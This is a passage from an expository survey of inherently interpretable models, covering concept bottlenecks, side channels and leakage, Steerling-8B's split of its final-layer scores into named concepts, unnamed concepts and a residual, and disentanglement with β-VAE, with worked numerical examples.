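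A radiologist can then ask whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not scored the joint space as narrow. She changes that score and runs f again. The result shows how the model uses the concept, but not whether the concept causes arthritis. Swelling, for instance, may help to predict arthritis without causing it, and a bottleneck model can still use it. Because g is still a deep network, the radiologist can see that the model found a bone spur but not how it detected the spur from the pixels.

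These models are supervised, so each training example needs labels for both the final answer and the concepts. The design is still the basis for unsupervised versions, because the bottleneck doesn't depend on where the final answer comes from. If f is a decoder that reconstructs the input, or a layer that predicts the next token, the answer comes from the data and only the concepts need labels. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats the concept bottleneck as a common framework for most later concept-based models.

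### Independent, sequential and joint training

Let c stand for the true concept values of a training example and y for its true answer. The loss L_C measures the errors in the concept scores, added up over the concepts, and L_Y measures the error in the final answer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training f and g, with each sum running over the training examples:

- Independent: choose g to minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c), and separately choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
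- Sequential: choose g in the same way, then choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint: choose f and g together to minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

Suppose g is bad at spotting bone spurs. Under independent training, f learns from the radiologists' values, so it gives bone spurs the weight that would be right if g detected them perfectly. Under sequential training, f trains on g's predictions, including the mistakes, and can learn to give bone spurs less weight. Joint training can also change g, so its "bone spurs" score may end up measuring whatever best predicts the grade instead of bone spurs.

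The constant λ sets the penalty for moving away from the named concepts. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has no assigned meanings. As λ grows very large, joint training resembles sequential training, because the penalty for any loss of concept accuracy in g outweighs any improvement in the final answer.

### Results on knee x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets. One had 36,369 knee x-rays, which the models graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had scored. The other had 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird annotations were noisy, so the researchers gave all birds of a species the same concept values.

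In the table, the x-ray errors are root mean squared errors and the bird errors are the share of wrong answers. The standard model had no concept labels, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

| Model | Arthritis grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
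| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard model | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |
| Standard model with concepts as extra targets | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

On x-rays, the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard model, with an error of 0.418 against 0.441. On birds it was somewhat less accurate, and the independent and sequential bottlenecks were clearly worse. Koh and colleagues describe the overall results as comparable.

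The last row probably gives a fairer comparison, because that model also trained on the concept labels but didn't have to compute its answer from the concepts. The joint bottleneck does about as well as that model on x-rays and 3.7 percentage points worse on birds. So some of the bottleneck's advantage over the standard x-ray model may come from the concept labels and not from the bottleneck.

The probe results support training a model on concepts when people already know which concepts they want. On x-rays, probes on the standard model had an average concept error of 0.68, against about 0.53 for the bottlenecks. On birds, the errors were 0.09 and 0.03. This gap is expected because the bottleneck's whole network was trained to predict the concepts, while a probe can only use what the standard model learned. A poor probe result may mean that the model doesn't represent the concept in a simple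 form. The x-ray results show that we can't count on finding radiologists' concepts in a model that wasn't trained on them.

Koh and colleagues also argued that a probe gives no clear way to change one concept inside a model without changing anything else. Researchers can now edit directions in freely trained models, as in the experiment that suppressed a refusal feature in Claude, but they still have to check what else each edit changes.

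Concept labels can reduce the number of training examples a model needs. The sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the x-rays did as well as the standard model trained on all of them. On birds, the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the standard model, but only when data were scarce.

To see when a bottleneck should help, Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of d input features and the answer is a noisy linear function of the k concepts. Excess error means the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. With a very large training set, they show that

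excess error of independent bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ [(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the variances of the noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input features, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11/1.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the concepts are much noisier than the answer, the ratio approaches one and the advantage disappears. The result assumes that the listed concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the answer.

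Koh and colleagues also tested whether bottlenecks rely less than a standard model on the background of a photograph. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species always appeared against the same kind of background, so a model could use the background to help identify the bird. For testing, they shuffled the pairing. The standard model misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. Birds of many species have black wings, so the concept predictor g was trained on black wings against many backgrounds and was less likely to associate them with any one. The bottlenecks still got almost half the birds wrong, and Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help with an arbitrary change in the data.

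### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur, she can correct the score, and f will compute a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the dataset's own labels, starting with the corrections that had helped most on separate data. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologists took part, so the experiment didn't test how well a person would make the corrections.

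For birds, the researchers corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups at random. They had to correct several groups to get a large improvement, and the joint model, the most accurate of the three before any corrections, didn't improve. One reason may be that f receives raw scores instead of probabilities in the sequential and joint bird models. Raw scores have no natural value for "yes", so the researchers had to substitute a typical high score. Corrections worked better in a joint model trained with probabilities as the input to f, but its error before correction was 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the original joint model.

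Independent training did best on both datasets once all the concepts had been corrected, though on x-rays it was slightly worse than the alternatives before any corrections. Its f was trained on true concept values, which are what a person supplies, while the other models' f was trained on g's predictions, which follow a different pattern. Using a linear function for f in the x-ray model, instead of a small neural network, made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

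In one x-ray experiment, replacing the joint model's scores with the radiologists' values slightly increased its error. The researchers had set λ to 0.01, so training put little weight on matching those values. For example, suppose g gives a severely narrowed joint a score of 5 where a radiologist would write 2. Joint training fits f to treat 5 as severe, so when someone enters the correct value of 2, f returns a milder grade. The bottleneck is still faithful in the sense that the output depends on the score, but the score no longer measures the concept it is named after.

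### Side channels

A strict bottleneck can use only the concepts on its list. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues cut the list for the bird dataset from 112 concepts to 22, and the accuracy of a bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no values fell from about 70% to 48%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete lists are normal, because labels are expensive and it's hard to know which concepts future tasks will need. Incomplete lists should be an even bigger problem for self-supervised encoders, which are trained for general use.

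One answer is to add a side channel, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the named concepts. The model then computes

ŷ = f(ĉ, z)

where ĉ holds the concept scores and z holds additional numbers that the model computes from the input and that nobody has named. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that many designs fit this description. In some, z is a list of extra units next to the concepts. In others, f adds a number computed from z to a score based on the concepts, or z selects which of several learned rules to apply to them.

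A side channel can supply information that the concepts lack, but it can also compensate for an f that is too simple. Debot and Marra give the example of an output that should be "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear f can't compute this from the two concepts, even though they determine the answer. With a side channel, the model can put "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" into z, and f only has to add them. So a model may rely on unnamed numbers even when its list of concepts is complete.

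The drawback, which Koh and colleagues had already noted, is that the side channel may also carry information about the named concepts. Suppose a model of the coloured squares should output 4 for a red square and 0 for any other. It could compute the output as ĉ + z, where ĉ is the "red" score and z is an unnamed unit whose learned value is 3 for red squares and 0 for others. If the model misclassifies a red square as blue, ĉ and z are both 0. A person who then corrects ĉ to 1 raises the output only to 1, not 4, because z is still 0.

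### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, try to add capacity without weakening corrections. Their models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For concept i, the network computes two vectors from the input, v⁺ for when the concept is present and v⁻ for when it is absent. It also computes a probability p that the concept is present, and passes the mixture

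v = p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

to f, along with the mixtures for the other concepts. To correct a concept, a person sets p to 1 or 0. For example, if v⁺ is (2, 1), v⁻ is (0, 3) and p is 0.1, f receives (0.2, 2.8). Setting p to 1 changes this to (2, 1), so the correction replaces everything that f receives about that concept.

The researchers also simulated corrections during training by replacing each predicted p with its true value a quarter of the time. They compared the concept embedding model with a model that has plain concept scores and enough unnamed units to make its bottleneck the same size. Both were accurate, but correcting concepts improved the concept embedding model considerably and had little effect on the other model.

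Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues say that all the information in their model flows through concepts. Debot and Marra classify the vectors as a side channel, which seems right, because a vector can carry much more information than whether its concept is present. In the bird model, the vectors for "has white wings" separated birds with white wings from birds without them, but within each group they also clustered by species. A person who reads a score of 0.9 for "white wings" can't see what other information the vector passes to f.

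This extra information makes the model more tolerant of a few wrong corrections, but it can reduce accuracy when the input is unusual. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added noise to bird photographs and then corrected every concept. A plain bottleneck was then as accurate as on clean photographs, because f received the same corrected numbers in both cases. A concept embedding model remained much less accurate, because it had computed v⁺ and v⁻ from the noisy image. Their remedy gives each concept a fixed pair of vectors plus an adjustment that depends on the input, and shrinks the adjustment when the model is unsure whether the concept is present.

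### Keeping corrections effective

Marcou and colleagues address the problem of the unchanged side channel with a model that learns how its unnamed units vary with its concept scores. When someone corrects a concept, the model adjusts those units to match. In the red square example, if the model had learned that z rises by 3 when ĉ rises by 1, correcting ĉ would also raise z, and the output would reach 4.

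This was not enough when the side channel was large. With 500 unnamed units, correcting concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. Corrections worked again once Marcou and colleagues added a training loss that penalises wrong answers after all concepts have been corrected.

People will rarely correct every concept, however. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird models with side channels and 50 named concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In models trained with a loss of the same kind, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point was higher than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues suggest that f had adapted to certain combinations of concept scores and unnamed units, and that a partial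 correction creates combinations that did not occur in training. Such a correction fails the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues, which requires that training has prepared the model for the change.

Penalizing any single correction that increases the error reduced the share of such orders to 51.4%. The average worst increase, measured in the training loss, fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, so the remaining harm was small. The models' accuracy before correction stayed at about 78%. Harm was more common when the list of concepts left out more of what the task required.

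## Named concepts inside generative and language models

In Verghese and colleagues' bird models, partial corrections did harm more often when the concept list left out more of what the task required. A generative model's list leaves out far more of what its task requires. A classifier that sorts coloured squares by size can ignore each square's position, but a decoder that redraws the picture has to put the square in the right place. If the decoder receives only yes-or-no answers for "red", "large" and "on the left", it can draw at most eight different pictures.

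Concept bottlenecks are harder to build for text. If a language model chose each token using only the topic of a news story, and there were four possible topics, it would have one fixed set of probabilities for each topic. It would use that set at every position in the story, so "the" would be as likely after "the" as after "in". A longer list of concepts would help, but the next token also depends on grammar, spelling, proper names and the wording of the last few sentences, and nobody has a list that covers them all.

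In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck generative models to deal with this. As Madsen and colleagues describe the design, the model computes

input → (c, u) → output

where c holds the scores of the named concepts, which need labels, and u is an unnamed channel that learns without labels and takes up whatever the names leave out. The unnamed channel is a side channel, so it could also carry copies of the named concepts. To discourage this, Ismail and colleagues add an orthogonality loss, which pushes the vectors in the unnamed channel to be at right angles to the vectors of the named concepts.

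However, orthogonal vectors can carry the same information. Suppose a model of the squares represents "red" along the direction (1, 0), and its unnamed channel adds (0, 1) whenever the square is red. The two vectors are orthogonal, but the unnamed channel also fully encodes whether the square is red. If someone changes the named score to "not red", the decoder can still get the colour from the unnamed channel.

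### Removing concepts from the unnamed units

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) took a more direct approach to the same problem. They fed the hidden state of Meta's language model Llama3-8B into two parallel layers. One layer has a unit for each named concept, with negative values set to zero. The other layer's units have no assigned meaning. A final linear layer uses both outputs to score every token in the vocabulary.

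Nothing so far stops the final layer from relying on the unnamed units and ignoring the concepts. Sun and colleagues therefore add a small linear classifier during training, which learns to identify the concept from the unnamed units. They train the unnamed units to make the classifier give every concept the same probability. This is called adversarial training, because the two parts have opposite objectives. The full loss is

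L = L_c + L_t + L_d + L_e + λR(W)

where L_c is the error in the concept scores, L_t is the error in predicting the next token, and L_d is the classifier's error. The term L_e is lowest when the classifier's probabilities are all equal. R(W) penalises the weights between concept units and tokens, so that each concept connects to fewer tokens. After training, Sun and colleagues discard the classifier.

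They tested the design on four labelled datasets, using each dataset's classes as the concepts. For the news dataset, the concepts were world, sport, business and technology. To see whether the concept units controlled the text, they set one unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. A model that ignored the change would succeed at a rate of one divided by the number of classes. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. Lower values usually mean more fluent text.

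| Dataset | Steering success | Success without adversarial training | Success if the model ignored the change | Perplexity | Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2 classes) | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 116.22 | 84.70 |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 13.03 | 6.62 |
| AG News (4) | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 18.25 | 12.52 |
| DBpedia (14) | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 37.59 | 41.50 |

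Adversarial training made steering more successful on every dataset. Without it, steering succeeded at about the chance rate on SST2 and at two to three times the chance rate on AG News and DBpedia, although Sun and colleagues describe these results as close to random. The concept units also detected the class of a text with accuracy less than one percentage point below that of a Llama3 model fine-tuned for that purpose.

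Perplexity was higher than the ordinary model's on three of the four datasets, and nearly twice as high on Yelp. Sun and colleagues consider these differences small because disfluent text can reach a perplexity of about 500.

They also built a chatbot with four concept units. Two units detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and the other two make the reply harmless or toxic. The chatbot classified requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its replies followed the chosen setting about 91% of the time.

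The adversarial classifier is linear, so training removes from the unnamed units only the information that a linear classifier can find. A more complicated function might still recover the concept from them. With 2 to 14 concepts, the model must still rely mostly on the unnamed units to write a sentence. A "sport" unit can make "goal" more likely, but it hardly affects the choice between "a" and "the" before it.

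### Steerling-8B's three-part split

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with about 8 billion parameters, uses 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones. The named concepts come from Atlas, a library that Guide Labs built with the help of other language models. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means it learns to restore tokens hidden at random in a passage. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens of a block in any order.

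At each position the transformer, the main part of the network, produces a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, h goes straight to the final layer, which scores the candidate tokens. Madsen and colleagues insert a step that rewrites it as

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum over the named concepts, k̂ = Σ k_i K_i. Here K_i is a fixed vector that the model learned for concept i in training, and k_i is the concept's activation, a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from h. The unknown part, û, is the same kind of sum over the unnamed concepts, and the residual is ε = h − k̂ − û. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at any position.

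The final layer is linear, so the score of a token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y is the final layer's vector for y. Suppose the model is scoring the token "court", and the named concepts contribute 1.2, the unnamed concepts 0.5 and the residual 0.3. The score is 2.0, and the concept layer's share is (1.2 + 0.5)/2.0, or 85%. The named concepts alone account for 60%.

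The named part of the score is a sum of contributions from each concept. If "legal text" has an activation of 0.8 and its vector has a dot product of 1.0 with the vector for "court", the concept contributes 0.8 to the score for "court". The remaining 0.4 might come from "formal tone". Setting "legal text" to zero then lowers the score by exactly 0.8 if the other terms stay fixed.

That proviso matters because the residual makes h̄ equal to h. If we removed "legal text" and then recomputed the residual, the residual would add back the missing 0.8 and the score would not change. Any vector can be written as a sum of chosen directions plus a remainder, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction plus its error is one such sum. So an exact split is not much of an achievement on its own. It is harder to train the model so that the named directions represent the concepts they are named after and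 the remainder is small.

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version with no residual. Its final layer received only k̂ + û, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in small models and found that leaving out the residual hurt performance. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, accuracy levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. They kept the residual but switched it off at random during training, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so that the model would rely on it less.

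Guide Labs' February 2026 post *Steerling-8B* reports a more favourable result. Removing the residual from the trained 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two findings are compatible because the large model had a residual during training, and randomly removing it prepared the model to work without it. The small model never had a residual.

### The losses that shape the concepts

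Steerling-8B trains on the usual language-modelling loss plus three others:

L = L_LM + λ_concept L_concept + λ_rec L_rec + λ_indep L_indep

The concept loss has to work with imprecise labels. Atlas labels chunks of text, typically about 150 tokens of web text or 256 of mathematics or code, without marking which tokens express a concept. Madsen and colleagues therefore combine the activations across a chunk into the probability that the concept appears in at least one token:

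k_chunk = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

where k_t is the concept's activation at token t. With three tokens and activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the label says that the concept is present, the loss is −log 0.64, and raising any of the three activations lowers it.

This formula lets the model assign the concept to any part of the chunk, but it also lets weak activations add up. In a chunk of 150 tokens, an activation of 0.01 at every token gives a combined probability of 0.78, so a concept can count as present without being strongly active at any token. The labels are also incomplete. Ismail and colleagues treat an unlabelled concept as unknown rather than absent, but the loss still penalises the model for detecting a concept that is present but unlabelled.

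The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the labelled ones don't. Its target is h minus the vectors of the concepts that the labels mark as present. Suppose h is (2, 1) and the chunk is labelled "legal text", a concept whose vector is (1.5, 0). The target for û is then (0.5, 1). If the model produces (0.5, 0.8), the squared error is 0.04. If the model's own activation for "legal text" is only 0.8, k̂ is (1.2, 0) and the residual is (0.3, 0.2), which contains the errors in both k̂ and û.

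The independence loss discourages the unnamed concepts from repeating the named ones. Over a batch of B tokens, it is

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(B − 1))

where Φ holds the values of k̂ for every token with their averages subtracted, Ψ holds the same for û, and d is the length of h. The product ΨᵀΦ measures how strongly each coordinate of û varies with each coordinate of k̂. This would catch the copy of "red" that passes the orthogonality test, because the copy switches on and off with the original.

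A loss that penalizes only linear correlation would miss some of the information that unnamed units carry about named concepts. Suppose half the squares are red and half are large, independently of each other, and an unnamed unit is active when exactly one of the two is true. That unit is uncorrelated with "red" and with "large", so the loss is zero, even though the two named concepts determine it completely. Madsen and colleagues defend a linear measure on the grounds that the final layer is linear, so the named and unnamed parts contribute separately to a score when they are linearly independent. Linear independence is a reasonable requirement for dividing up a score, but it doesn't guarantee that the unnamed units carry no information about the named concepts.

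The names can also become inaccurate because the concept activations feed into the output, so the language-modelling loss can push the "legal text" activation to carry other information that helps predict tokens. Madsen and colleagues counter this with teacher forcing, in which they replace the model's concept activations with the true labels, with some probability, before computing the output. When they do, any extra information in the activations can't help prediction because it never reaches the final layer.

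Koh and colleagues' independent training uses the true concept labels at every step. But Steerling-8B has no labels when people use it, so it must also train on its own predictions. Madsen and colleagues start pretraining with labels at every step, then reduce the probability of using them to 0.5. In a small trial, reducing it to zero didn't hurt performance, but the concepts matched their names much less well. A language model rated the match between each concept's name and the tokens it promotes at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5. For the full model, the probability dropped to zero only in a later stage of training.

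### Entanglement late in training

The independence loss stayed near zero for the first two-thirds of pretraining. It then rose sharply and peaked at about 2.7, so the named and unnamed concepts had begun to carry overlapping information. This overlap can weaken edits to the model. For example, turning off "legal text" may leave much of the legal writing in place if the unnamed concepts also represent it.

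Madsen and colleagues blame the rise in the loss on two training schedules. By that point, training was hiding most of the tokens in each passage and replacing fewer of the model's own predictions with ideal values. They base this explanation on comparing the timing of the schedules with the rise in the loss, which is suggestive but doesn't separate the two causes. They had seen no sign of the problem in their smaller trial runs.

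During another 150 billion tokens of training, they hid fewer tokens and split the independence loss into two terms, one for û against k̂ and one for the residual against k̂. The loss between named and unnamed concepts fell 19%, from 1.907 to 1.546, but remained far from its level in the early run.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues define what they think a model must satisfy to be interpretable by design. Agreement and validity are their two conditions for testing faithfulness, and they add three more:

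- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for that kind of change.
- Interpretation: each variable's description accurately says what the variable represents.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

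The first three concern what the variable does, and the last two concern whether a person can learn much from it. A variable called "sports" that also encodes gender could satisfy the first three, because removing it would change the score by the predicted amount. It would fail interpretation, because the name leaves out gender.

They accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in particular cases, but object that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing guarantees the conditions these methods need. They cite work in which probes recovered linguistic information accurately even from randomised embeddings, and a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on some tests of probing and editing. Gradient methods measure the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know the effect of removing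 a word altogether.

Another objection to post-hoc explanations is that even a perfectly faithful one may describe an accident of one training run, because two equally accurate models can work differently inside. Madsen and colleagues reply that their concept list is the same in every run. The explanations therefore use the same concepts, but two runs could still give "legal text" different contributions to the same prediction.

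The argument shows that post-hoc methods lack a guarantee, but they may still work. Researchers can test agreement after training, as Anthropic did when it suppressed a refusal feature. Steerling-8B's own guarantee is also narrower than the list suggests, because only nativeness and exact agreement follow from the arithmetic of the last step. Interpretation and coverage depend on how well training worked.

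This way of measuring influence is only partly valid, because it uses some inputs that the model wasn't trained on. Madsen and colleagues measure the influence of a word in the prompt using Integrated Gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. The mask token is a better baseline than a vector of zeros because the model learned what a masked position means during training. However, the method also evaluates blends of the mask and the real word, which training doesn't include. Pretraining also included no edits to concepts, so Madsen and colleagues added some in the later training stage.

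### How much the named concepts explain

The split covers only the last step of the computation. It doesn't explain how the 32 transformer layers before that step turn the text into h. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable."

In one of their examples, a user asks whether to put all of their savings into one stock, and the model advises spreading the risk. The leading concepts for a passage of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". The user can see from these which topics and styles raised the scores of the chosen words, but not how the model arrived at its advice or whether it would have given the opposite advice with the same topics active.

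Exact agreement has the same limit, since it holds only for one prediction, when someone edits a term in the final sum. Guide Labs usually steers by adding a concept's vector inside earlier layers. The effect then passes through nonlinear steps, so the simple arithmetic no longer applies.

To measure coverage, Madsen and colleagues use concept contribution:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

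averaged over predictions on text held out from training. For the finished Steerling-8B it is 0.876, up from 0.851 after pretraining. The absolute values can make this figure misleading. If the named concepts contribute 3, the unnamed ones −2.5 and the residual 0.5, the measure is 92%, but the first two nearly cancel and the residual supplies half of the total score of 1.

A model's choice of token also depends on the differences between scores. Suppose "judge" receives the same 1.2 and 0.5 from the concept layer as "court" in the earlier example, but −0.5 from the residual instead of 0.3. "Court" then beats "judge" by 0.8 entirely because of the residual, even though the concept layer contributes 85% of the score for "court".

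The bigger problem is that 0.876 counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, as does the figure of over 84% that Guide Labs gave in February. In either average, the share of the named concepts alone could be anything up to the combined figure. Calculating that share requires keeping only |k̂ · W_y| in the numerator, as in the 60% of the worked example. It matters more than the combined figure to someone who wants explanations in terms chosen before training.

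There is reason to think the unnamed concepts account for much of the combined share. The reconstruction loss trains them to represent everything the labels leave out, so the combined share could approach 100% even if the named concepts contributed almost nothing. In a small trial, Madsen and colleagues changed only the unnamed concepts, storing them in a more compressed form. The combined share fell from about 90% to about 80% as the residual's contribution grew.

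An unnamed concept can be named later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes finding the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most strongly and naming the concept after what they have in common. Some of the concepts are easy to recognise, such as British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. Most unnamed concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones, though a language model rated both groups as similarly clear. This naming is post-hoc explanation, applied to units that training had already at least partly separated from the named concepts.

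## The case for separating factors without naming them

Guide Labs could name some of Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts because the model kept them separate. Disentanglement relies on the same kind of separation but needs no list of named concepts. If the data come from a few factors that vary independently, and the model gives each factor its own latent unit, a person can learn what a unit does by changing it and looking at the result, so nobody has to label the training data.

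Another reason to avoid labels, besides their cost, is that people may label inconsistently and leave out factors they find hard to identify, as Kim and Mnih (2018) point out in *Disentangling by Factorising*. A model trained without labels can still learn such factors. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, trained one on pictures of chairs. It learned which way a chair faces, as an earlier method had done using labels, but it also had units for the chair's width and leg style, which nobody had labelled. It could draw an armchair on the round base of an office chair, a combination missing from the dataset.

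Separate factors are also easier to recombine. A classifier that uses a unit for shape to recognise apples should work as well on big red apples as on small green ones. The benefit may be greatest for data that people can't read by eye, such as the gene sequences and proteins mentioned in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024).

This case assumes that people will care about the factors behind the data. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) concede in *InfoGAN* that separating the factors of an image wouldn't help with an unnatural task, such as telling whether the image has an odd or even number of red pixels.

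### The variational autoencoder and β-VAE

Most methods for disentanglement build on the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An ordinary autoencoder turns a picture into one fixed number per latent unit. The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each unit, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Training maximises

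E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the picture, z is the vector of random values and E is the average over those values. The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original picture, so it rewards good reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) is from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard normal for every unit. For a single unit, the divergence is

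½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every picture has a divergence of zero, but it gives the decoder only noise. A unit with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a divergence of ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The unit is therefore worth using only if it raises the log-probability of the picture by more than 0.818 nats.

Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE multiplies the divergence by a constant β, usually greater than 1. At β = 4, training favours using the same unit only if it improves reconstruction by more than 3.27 nats. If the unit improves reconstruction by 2 nats, training will favour using it at β = 1 but shutting it off at β = 4. A higher β thus leaves the model with only the information that helps reconstruction most.

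Higgins and colleagues found that raising β helped only up to a point. When β was too high, the representation became entangled again because the model no longer had room for all the factors and merged several of them. The best value varies with the dataset and the architecture. They suggest choosing it with a small set of labels or, without labels, by looking at how changing each unit changes the images.

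### Why the units line up with the factors

A model that has to limit the information it stores could still store mixtures of factors, such as size plus position and size minus position, instead of giving each factor its own unit. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggest that factors separate because some matter more than others for reconstruction. If a square is a few pixels out of place, most of the reconstruction is wrong, whereas a small error in size affects only its border.

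Suppose the decoder needs position to within about 0.1, on a scale where position has a standard deviation of 1, but needs size only to within 0.5. If a unit's values are spread across the dataset like a standard normal, its average divergence is −ln σ. Separate units for position and size then use 2.30 and 0.69 nats, about 3.00 in total. Now suppose the two units instead hold the sum and difference of position and size, rescaled to the same spread. Noise in either unit affects both factors, so both units need a σ of 0.1 to keep position accurate, and the total is 4.61 nats. The extra 1.61 nats make size more precise than the decoder needs.

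This works only because the encoder adds noise to each unit independently (a diagonal covariance). *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* notes that people usually choose this form because it takes little computation, so variational autoencoders seem to disentangle partly by accident. The explanation is also incomplete, because Higgins and colleagues found separate units for horizontal and vertical position, even though mixing two factors that need the same precision uses no extra information.

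Noise also encourages the model to give similar pictures similar values. When the noisy values for two pictures overlap, the decoder may confuse the pictures, and the resulting error is smaller if they look alike. Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary variational autoencoder and a β-VAE on pictures of a blurry dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary model spread the two factors over four units, and small changes to a unit sometimes made the dot jump. The β-VAE used two units, and changing them moved the dot smoothly.

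Another experiment gave a decoder the true factors of dSprites, a dataset of drawn shapes, and gradually raised the amount of information it could receive. Below 5 nats, the decoder used only position. It also reproduced size by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. This supports the claim that factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. But the decoder received the factors already separated, so the experiment doesn't test whether an encoder can find them in the pixels.

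Burgess and colleagues used the result to change how β-VAE is trained. They replaced the penalty β · KL with γ · |KL − C|. Here C is a target amount of information that rises during training, and γ sets how strictly the model must match that target. The model can then learn the most useful factors first and add others as C grows.

### Penalising dependence between units

β-VAE penalises all information in the representation, including information that the decoder needs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the divergence, averaged over the dataset, is a sum of three parts:

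average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Π q(z_j)) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

Here q(z) is the distribution of representations over the whole dataset and q(z_j) is the distribution of unit j alone. I(x; z) is the mutual information between picture and representation, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The middle part is the total correlation, which is zero only if the units are statistically independent. The last part measures how far each unit's overall distribution is from the standard normal.

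If two units are each positive half the time and negative half the time, and they always agree, their total correlation is ln(½ ÷ ¼), or 0.69 nats. The ½ is the probability of each agreeing pair of values, and the ¼ is the probability that pair would have if the units were independent. Independent units have a total correlation of zero.

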